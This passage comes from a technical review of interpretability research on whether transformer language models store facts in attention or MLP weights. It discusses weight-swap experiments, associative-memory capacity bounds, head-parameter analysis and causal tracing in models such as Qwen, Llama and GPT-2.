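To find which components make up the recall pathway, Nief and colleagues needed to separate learning the task from learning the facts. They trained one model, the task model, on text that always mentioned the two actors in the same order, for instance Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett. They trained another, the relation model, on text with both orders. Language models that learn a relationship in one direction usually fail to recall it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse, so only the relation model should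 be able to name Cruise when the prompt starts with Hartnett.

They then moved parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. Moving the MLP layers and the heads' output matrices worked nearly as well as moving the MLP layers and all the attention matrices. The last quarter of the layers accounted for most of this effect in Gemma and Llama. Moving the MLP layers without the output matrices lowered top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

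A further experiment used a hybrid of three models. The base was a pretrained model that had seen none of the film data. At the last token, its attention output matrices and MLP layers were replaced with those from the relation model, and its other attention weights with those from the task model. Recall also required the task model's attention weights at the first actor's name. So attention weights can be necessary for recalling a fact even if they come from a model that could not answer the question.

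This helps explain why knockout experiments like those of Geva and colleagues make attention look so important. According to Nief and colleagues, a model needs attention that has learned the task, but most of the attention weights don't need to have learned the particular fact.

Leaving out the attention output matrix hurt performance in both models. This matrix is half of the OV map, the part of a head that could store an association, so the results don't support a split in which attention handles the task and late MLP layers hold the facts. The abstract of the published version by Nief and colleagues comes close to claiming that split, since it places the entity-specific step in the MLPs of the final layers.

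That drop has at least three possible explanations. Nief and colleagues suggest that the new output matrices write a signal that triggers the right lookup in the MLP layers. The output matrices might also contain part of the association between the two actors. Or the MLP layers, having trained alongside the new output matrices, might respond poorly to what the old ones write, in which case the drop would be weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

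The small contribution of the other attention matrices is also limited evidence, because it mainly shows that new query matrices added little. At the last token, new key and value matrices affect only how that token attends to itself, since the model has already computed the keys and values of every earlier token. The comparison therefore does not test whether value matrices at the first actor's name learned something about the pair. The task model's training data also included the same two actors together, in the other order, so a swap between the models would not reveal any knowledge of the pair that both had.

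### Old MLP weights with new attention weights

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* separates attention weights from MLP weights more cleanly, in a much simpler setting. Its models had one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP, and they were trained to predict random strings of 100 zeros and ones. After 40,000 training steps, all the strings were replaced with new ones and training continued for another 40,000 steps. By the end, the models had learned the new strings and forgotten the old ones.

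The study then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights from just before the switch. With no further training, this hybrid predicted the forgotten strings better than chance. The strings were random, so the hybrid could not have predicted them from general patterns, and the same attention weights had failed when paired with the new MLP weights. Restoring the old MLP weights must therefore have brought back information about particular strings.

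The attention weights could still work because what they had learned also applied to new strings. The study presented 1,000 strings that the model had never seen and trained linear classifiers to identify each one from the attention output. These classifiers were right more than 80% of the time from early in training, while classifiers that used the MLP output stayed well below 50%. The attention layer could not have memorised unseen strings, so it must pass on which string the model is reading, and the MLP then has to supply the next bit.

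In another test, the study froze the attention weights and trained only the MLP on unseen strings. Models learned these strings better when their attention output distinguished strings more clearly. When attention weights were zero throughout, models failed to learn even the original training strings. A head can therefore enable memorisation by passing the right cue to the weights that store the memory.

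This is good evidence that the MLP stored string-specific information, but it does not show that attention stored none. The study does not report the opposite hybrid, with old attention weights and new MLP weights. The hybrid's attention weights also developed from weights that had trained on the old strings for 40,000 steps, so they may have kept some trace of those strings. A stricter test would use attention weights from a model that had never seen the old strings, although independently trained models may be too different to combine.

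The architecture also prevents heads from extracting facts that the MLP has looked up, as earlier experiments found they do for athletes' sports. The model's single attention layer comes before the MLP, so no head can read the MLP's output. Because the heads deliver only the cue, the experiment cannot show how often heads in a deep language model extract facts stored in MLP layers.

### What a graft carries over

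Swapping weights can restore an answer without moving a fact. Feng and colleagues showed this with OLMo-7B. They first taught it invented statements of the form "John Doe dax Tokyo", then a consequence of each, such as "John Doe wug the tiger", with a different animal for each city. They subtracted the weights after the first stage from those after the second, and added the difference to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people.

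If the difference contained a list of people and their animals, the new model would output each person's original animal. If it contained a conversion from cities to animals, the new model would output the animal for the person's new city. On average, the animal for the new city moved from rank 9.13 to rank 1.13 of 20, again counting from zero. The original animal moved from 8.55 to 3.30, so the difference carried over mostly the conversion and some of the list.

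As a control, they trained the original model directly on the consequences, without teaching it the cities first, and grafted that weight difference instead. The original animal then reached rank 0.43, while the animal for the new city stayed near chance, at 8.38. Training on the same statements had therefore produced mostly a list of people and animals when the model had not been taught the cities, and mostly a conversion when it had.

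The conversion is also an association, because it stores which animal goes with which city. But when the model is asked which animal goes with John Doe, the conversion acts as extraction, because it depends on a city that other weights supply. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the effect at suitable training settings, though their grafts also carried over more of the original list.

An experimenter studying ordinary facts could distinguish storage from extraction by grafting weights from one model into another that has learned conflicting facts about the same subjects, as Feng and colleagues did. The second model should give the first model's answers if the grafted weights store the facts, and its own answers if they only extract them.

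### When a swap succeeds and when it fails

A successful swap is stronger evidence of storage than a high ablation score. If a model has never learned a set of arbitrary facts, and new weights in one component make it answer most of them correctly, those weights must contain information about which answer goes with which subject. This inference holds only if the receiving model lacked the facts and the test rules out guessing from a short list. A successful swap also does not show that the component is the only place the fine-tuned model stores the facts, since OLMo's mayor facts survived the loss of either block of layers.

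A failed swap proves much less, because the two halves of a hybrid have not trained together. In the arrangement with $n$, the MLP layer learns to write 3 units of this new direction, and the head learns to turn it into $p$. Moving only the new MLP layer into the old model gives a logit difference of 0, because the old head does not turn $n$ into $p$. Moving only the new head also gives 0, because the old MLP layer never writes $n$. Moving both gives the full 2.7.

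One of the two components stores the fact, even though two swaps in a row failed. If the MLP layer writes $n$ for every landmark in Paris, then $n$ is a new code for the city, so the MLP layer stores the tower's location and the head extracts it. If the MLP layer writes $n$ only for the Eiffel Tower, the head stores the location, as in Case B. The three swaps give the same results either way, and only a test with other landmarks would distinguish the two possibilities.

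Mismatch also seems to occur in practice. Nief and colleagues report that their grafted models sometimes gave most of the probability to punctuation or common words such as "the". They suspect that mixing old and new features left the models uncertain, which led them to predict frequent tokens. Using top-five accuracy reduces this problem, but an answer that the mismatch pushed down to sixth place would still be counted as lost.

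One control is to test the hybrid on facts that both parent models know. If it fails on those too, the swap has damaged the recall mechanism, and its failure on the new fact is only weak evidence of where that fact is stored. If it still answers them correctly, its failure on the new fact is more likely due to missing content, though the new fact may depend on a code like $n$ that the old facts do not use. Swapping larger groups of components can reveal such dependencies but locates the fact less precisely.

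Even a clean result applies most directly to facts learned by fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that two learning rates taught OLMo-7B the trained statements equally well, but the model was much better at drawing the implications with one rate than with the other. If details of a short training run can change how usable a fact is, they may also change where the model stores it. A fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location, which appears many times in different contexts during the original training, could be stored in quite different weights from a made-up film cast learned in ten passes over a few templates.

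## How far knowledge also sits in attention weights

Many of the experiments so far fit the view that MLP layers store facts and attention heads move them. The evidence for this division is good for some facts, such as athletes' sports in Pythia, but the architecture does not require it. Nief and colleagues' results fit it poorly, because newly learned facts partly depended on the heads' output matrices.

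### A head's OV map as a memory

In Case B, the small network in which a head stores the fact, the OV map turns the Eiffel Tower's identity into Paris and the Colosseum's into Rome. The same design works for any number of subjects. Let $e_x$ be a vector of length 1 that identifies subject $x$, and $u_{f(x)}$ the direction of its answer. An associative memory adds up one product for each pair:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_x e_x^{\top}\, u_{f(x)}$$

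A head that reads subject $q$ then writes

$$e_q W_{OV} = u_{f(q)} + \sum_{x \neq q} (e_q \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x)}$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from other subjects. If all the identity vectors are perpendicular, there is no interference, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular vectors.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a matrix can store far more associations when the vectors are random, and so only nearly perpendicular, than when they are exactly perpendicular. The interference is usually small enough that the right answer still scores highest, and the number of associations can grow roughly in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix. An attention head's map passes through only $m$ dimensions, which lowers the limit to roughly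 $md$. A head in GPT-2 XL has 64 dimensions and reads vectors with 1,600, so $md$ is 102,400. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, but a head this size should easily have room for the capitals of some 200 countries.

The theorem assumes that every subject has a different answer, so it does not cover landmarks that share a city, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in Paris. When many subjects share an answer, the capacity of a linear map may be as low as $d$.

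A factual question also specifies a relation, and Nichani and colleagues give two ways for a one-layer transformer to handle it. In one, the heads store all the facts. Their OV maps turn each token into the sum of all the answers that go with it. Suppose the model stores two facts about the tower, that it stands in Paris and that it opened in 1889. The tower's token adds 1 unit each of "Paris" and "1889", and the words asking for a city add 1 unit of every city. Paris gets 2 units and no other answer gets more than 1. This works only if no answer belongs to two relations. If some other relation linked the tower to Rome, Rome would get 2 units as well.

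*Summing Up the Facts* found that the outputs of subject heads and relation heads add up in a similar way in Pythia. This is only weak evidence that Pythia's heads store facts, because earlier layers had already enriched the vectors those heads read. In the construction, by contrast, the tower's vector is random, so the answer can only come from the OV map.

In the other design, the heads copy the subject's and relation's vectors to the last position, and an MLP layer turns their sum into the answer. Either design can reach 100% accuracy if the number of weights that store the facts grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

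Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer models of many shapes on random facts. The number of facts a model could learn depended on its total number of weights. For one set of 1,024 facts, models could make up for a smaller MLP layer with more attention weights, or the reverse, as long as attention had enough weights to pick out the subject and relation from the surrounding filler. They take this as evidence that a model can store facts in its attention and MLP weights at the same time, and leave open whether larger models do.

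In a simplified attention-only version of the model, the associations for relations formed first. For a while, the model's answers were plausible for the relation but did not depend on the subject. A head that ends up storing facts may therefore look like a relation head for part of its training.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, analysed a model with a single attention head, no MLP layer and fixed token vectors, so the head's value matrix has to hold everything the model memorises. They define a fact's salience as how strongly that matrix raises the right answer's score when the head attends only to the subject.

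Suppose the salience of a person's true occupation is 4, and the question's own token raises "actor" by 2. With half its attention on each token, the head writes 2 units of the true occupation and 1 of "actor", and the model answers correctly. If only a fifth of the attention goes to the person, the head writes 0.8 and 1.6, and the model answers "actor". The value matrix still stores the occupation, but the query and key matrices, which do the routing, keep it out of the answer. Because the same head does both the storing and the routing, ablating the whole head would not separate the two.

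Ghosal and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on facts with low salience can shift attention away from the subject in this way. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the better-known half of the facts gave scores 4% to 7% higher than fine-tuning on the other half, as the analysis predicts. But these tests measured only the models' answers, so they are not evidence that the models' value matrices store the facts.

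### Models with small MLP layers or none

One direct way to test whether attention can store knowledge without MLP layers is to remove those layers before training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then estimated how many bits of this information each model had learned per weight.

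When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models learned about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Shrinking the MLP layers to a quarter of their size or removing them did not change this ratio. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that attention layers can store knowledge too. The embeddings are unlikely to have held all of the knowledge, because each name was one of 160 million possible combinations of shared parts, and the embedding of a single part does not identify a person.

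The ratio is per weight, so removing the MLP layers from a model of fixed width and depth reduces its capacity. A standard layer has $4d^2$ attention weights and $8d^2$ MLP weights. At 2 bits per weight, the full layer can hold $24d^2$ bits, and its attention weights alone can hold $8d^2$, a third as much.

Success without MLP layers also does not show where a model that has them keeps its facts. A rough calculation helps here. If attention stored nothing in the models with quarter-size MLP layers, the $2d^2$ MLP weights in each layer would have to hold everything that the layer's $6d^2$ weights hold on average:

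$$\frac{2 \times 6d^2}{2d^2} = 6 \text{ bits per MLP weight}$$

The highest ratio in any of the standard GPT-2 models tested was 2.3. By the same reasoning, MLP weights in a standard model would need to hold 3 bits each. The calculation suggests that attention held a good part of the facts, at least in the models with small MLP layers. It is not proof, because it ignores embeddings and no experiment measured how much MLP weights can hold by themselves.

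MLP layers mattered more when training was short. When each fact appeared only 100 times, standard GPT-2 models learned about 1 bit per weight, and removing the MLP layers cut that figure by a factor of more than 1.5. Shrinking the MLP layers to a quarter of their size still made almost no difference, so a model may need some MLP weights to learn rare facts efficiently. If this carries over to ordinary training text, where the Eiffel Tower's location appears far more than 1,000 times, attention could hold a larger share of famous facts than of obscure ones, though these experiments did not test that.

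### Heads that turn countries into capitals

Large pretrained models do contain heads whose weights link countries to their capitals. Geva and colleagues had looked for such links in heads that were active on particular prompts. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched every head in six models without running the models at all. Their method, MAPS, computes

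$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

which is close to the matrix $G$ that Geva and colleagues used, so the row for "France" again shows which tokens the head would raise on reading that name. A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the right answer is among the top 10 tokens in the row (25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). Heads that scored at least 15% counted as implementing the relation.

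For the country-to-capital relation in Llama-3.1-8B, these scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the heads' outputs when the model processed a sentence about each country. The correlation was just under 0.5 for the relation between products and the companies that make them. Scores based on single-token names also mostly predicted the heads' behaviour on longer names.

Elhelo and Geva then zeroed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 in Pythia-12B. The table gives the model's accuracy on prompts that need the relation.

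| Relation | No heads removed | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Object to category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Removing the capital heads left accuracy on other relations unchanged, so the damage was specific to capitals. The drops were often smaller in Llama 3.1. Accuracy also collapsed for copying names (last row), a task that gives the heads nothing to store, so a drop after ablation does not by itself show that the removed heads store knowledge.

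The scores are better evidence than the ablation because they come from weights. But $M$ is a product of three matrices, and the link between France and Paris could be in any of them. France's embedding might already contain some of the direction $p$ for Paris, for example after training on text that mentions the two together. A head that only extracts the capital from any country's embedding would then get a high score even though it doesn't store the link. If the embedding only identifies France, the OV map has to hold the link itself.

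One way to help tell these apart is to test a linear map from embeddings to capitals on countries left out of its training, as with the landmark probes. Success would point to extraction, but failure would be harder to interpret because there may be too few countries to fit the map.

Earlier attribution studies of GPT-2 small and medium had identified a few heads that copy names or supply capitals. Elhelo and Geva's search recovered all of them and found another 25 heads in the small model and 46 in the medium one that perform similar operations. Across the six models, heads implemented a given relation to widely varying degrees, with no sharp break between a few strong heads and the rest. A ranking based on one task can therefore be concentrated in a few heads even when many others have similar associations in their weights.

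### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that attention stores facts in modern models, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token did the most to recover the correct answer's probability. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had unusually large effects, mostly concentrated in a single layer.

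Choe and colleagues next used severing, a variant of causal tracing from Meng and colleagues' work. Severing restores a clean hidden state, as before, but holds either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. If the restored state affects the model's output through MLP layers, severing those layers should remove most of the effect. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when Choe and colleagues severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

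| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

Qwen hardly differs from LLaMA by this measure, and attention matters less in both than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues attribute the small attention effect to a weakness of severing, which lets information blocked in one attention layer take another route. They therefore used a harsher test, zeroing the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token in five consecutive layers.

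Choe and colleagues zeroed early attention layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and measured the objects rate, the share of the model's top 50 tokens that are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The rate fell substantially. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial portion of their factual associations in early attention layers, and that editing methods should target these layers.

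A rival reading is that early attention assembles the subject's name and MLP layers look up the facts. Case A, where an MLP layer stores the tower's location and a later head copies it, can illustrate this if we add an early head that reads "Eiffel" and writes the tower's identity $t$ at "Tower". Noise on the subject removes $t$. Restoring the early head's clean output brings $t$ back, the MLP layer maps it to Paris, and the answer recovers completely. If the experimenter instead restores the hidden state after this head, severing attention at "Tower" does not reduce the recovery, because $t$ is already there, but severing the MLP layer eliminates the recovery. Zeroing the early head also destroys the answer, because the MLP layer never receives $t$. The network therefore reproduces all three of the Qwen results even though its attention weights contain nothing about Paris.

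If early attention alone stored the facts, the loss of 83.55% would be hard to explain. A state restored after the lookup would already contain the answer, so the MLP layers at the subject would have little to add. Alternative routes might explain why severing attention has so little effect, but they don't explain the large effect of severing MLP layers. MLP layers might still convert or amplify an answer that attention supplied, and attention and MLP layers might each store part of it.

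The harsher test does not rule out the assembly reading either. Like Geva and colleagues' enrichment experiment, it removes the subject's identity along with everything else the layers write, and counts related words instead of testing the requested fact.

Choe and colleagues tested one form of the assembly reading by repeating the restoration experiment on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which leave no name to put together. Early attention still had larger effects in the two Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. This counts against the idea that long names cause the difference between model families.

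A broader version of that reading is still viable. A head can attend to the subject's own token, and its clean output will then identify the subject even when the name is one token long. Restoring that output gives later MLP layers the identity that noise had removed. Early attention may also bring words from earlier in the prompt to the subject, as it did in LLaDA-8B with words expressing the relation.

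The pattern varies within model families. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost more from zeroing early attention, although its restoration effects there were unremarkable. GPT-2 Large had sizeable attention effects, and the 7B DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, the number and type of heads, tokenizers and vocabulary size, but none explained which models relied on early attention.

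### Deciding between storage and assembly

The simplest next step is to repeat the severing and zeroing tests on single-token subjects. If zeroing early attention does much less damage there, early attention matters mostly because it combines the parts of a name. If the damage is the same, early attention must do something else that the model depends on.

A second experiment would reverse one by Google DeepMind's team, which averaged out most attention layers and found that MLP layers could still produce an athlete's sport. In Qwen, an experimenter could average out the early MLP layers at the subject, leave attention running, and train a probe to recover the answer. The probe would need separate training and test subjects, and a comparison with the same probe on the input embeddings. If the answer is much easier to recover after early attention alone than from the embeddings, attention is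 probably supplying the fact. If the answer can be recovered only with the MLP layers running, that would support the assembly reading.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a Qwen model on conflicting facts, with the embeddings frozen, and then swap weights between them. If moving the early value and output matrices from the first copy to the second makes the second give the first's answers, those matrices store the facts, but if only moving the MLP layers does this, the MLP layers store them.

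Meng and colleagues' attention edit in GPT-2 XL cannot stand in for this test, since it changed one late layer in a different model.

### Whether MLP layers pass the same tests

Some of the evidence that MLP layers store knowledge has the same weaknesses as the evidence for attention. In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for MLP neurons in BERT that seemed to store particular facts. They identified these neurons with integrated gradients, which adds up a neuron's gradient as its activation rises from zero to its normal value. Suppressing or amplifying the neurons changed the model's predictions.

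In 2024, Niu and colleagues showed that the method used to find "knowledge neurons" finds neurons for grammatical patterns just as readily, so it is not specific to stored facts. Altering such neurons usually changed the probabilities of the answers but not which answer ranked first.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 20 factual prompts. If the neurons stored facts, prompts about Paris and Jupiter should pick out different ones. But eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring ones on at least 16 of the prompts. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's top 20 belonged to a set of 27 general-purpose neurons that Balogh had identified separately, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. (Balogh acknowledges that chance is a lenient baseline, because influential neurons will tend to appear in both sets.)

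Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose on 17 of the 20 prompts and clearly fell on only one. These neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the", so removing them makes the factual answer more likely. Balogh describes their role as routing, in a looser sense than determining where an attention head reads, and argues that using integrated gradients to locate knowledge confuses influence with storage.

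That is a good argument against calling these neurons stores of facts, but it covers only the last MLP layer of one small model. That layer acts at the end of the prompt, after attention has delivered most of the answer. The evidence for lookup concerns earlier MLP layers, at the subject's tokens. So Balogh's suggestion that editing MLP weights changes routing instead of stored facts does not follow for ROME, which edits those earlier layers. Balogh also concludes that the knowledge arrives through attention, but even if it does, the heads may be carrying what earlier MLP layers looked up.

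Other researchers build MLP layers that store facts by design. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $A$ and $G$ are random, and $B$ adds up one product for each fact, much like the OV map above. The layer approximately squares the overlap between the subject it receives and each stored one. An overlap of 0.1 therefore causes interference of only about 0.01, and the layer can hold close to the theoretical maximum number of facts for its size.

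Garcia and colleagues also found that storing a fact is not enough to make it usable. Attention delivers a noisy version of the subject, so the right answer has to score higher than the others by a clear margin. MLP layers with a very small margin answered correctly when tested alone but failed inside a transformer. In small transformers with a large enough margin, replacing the whole MLP layer with one built for a new set of facts changed the intended answers almost perfectly. When a tenth of the facts changed, the scores of existing editing methods fell as low as about 30%.

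The construction is strong evidence that MLP layers can store facts efficiently, but not that pretrained models store them this way. Garcia and colleagues assume that knowledge resides in MLP layers. They prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer can be rewritten as a memory of this type. But the proof treats whatever the layer outputs for a set of inputs as the stored values, so it applies equally to a layer that stores no facts about landmarks.

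*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses an even more explicit lookup table. Its MLP layer has three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, or 15,000 neurons for 100 subjects and 50 answers. Given any two of the subject, relation and answer, the layer recovers the third. The paper freezes this layer and analyses how the rest of the model learns to use it. The facts are in the MLP layer by design, as they are in the attention weights in Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction.
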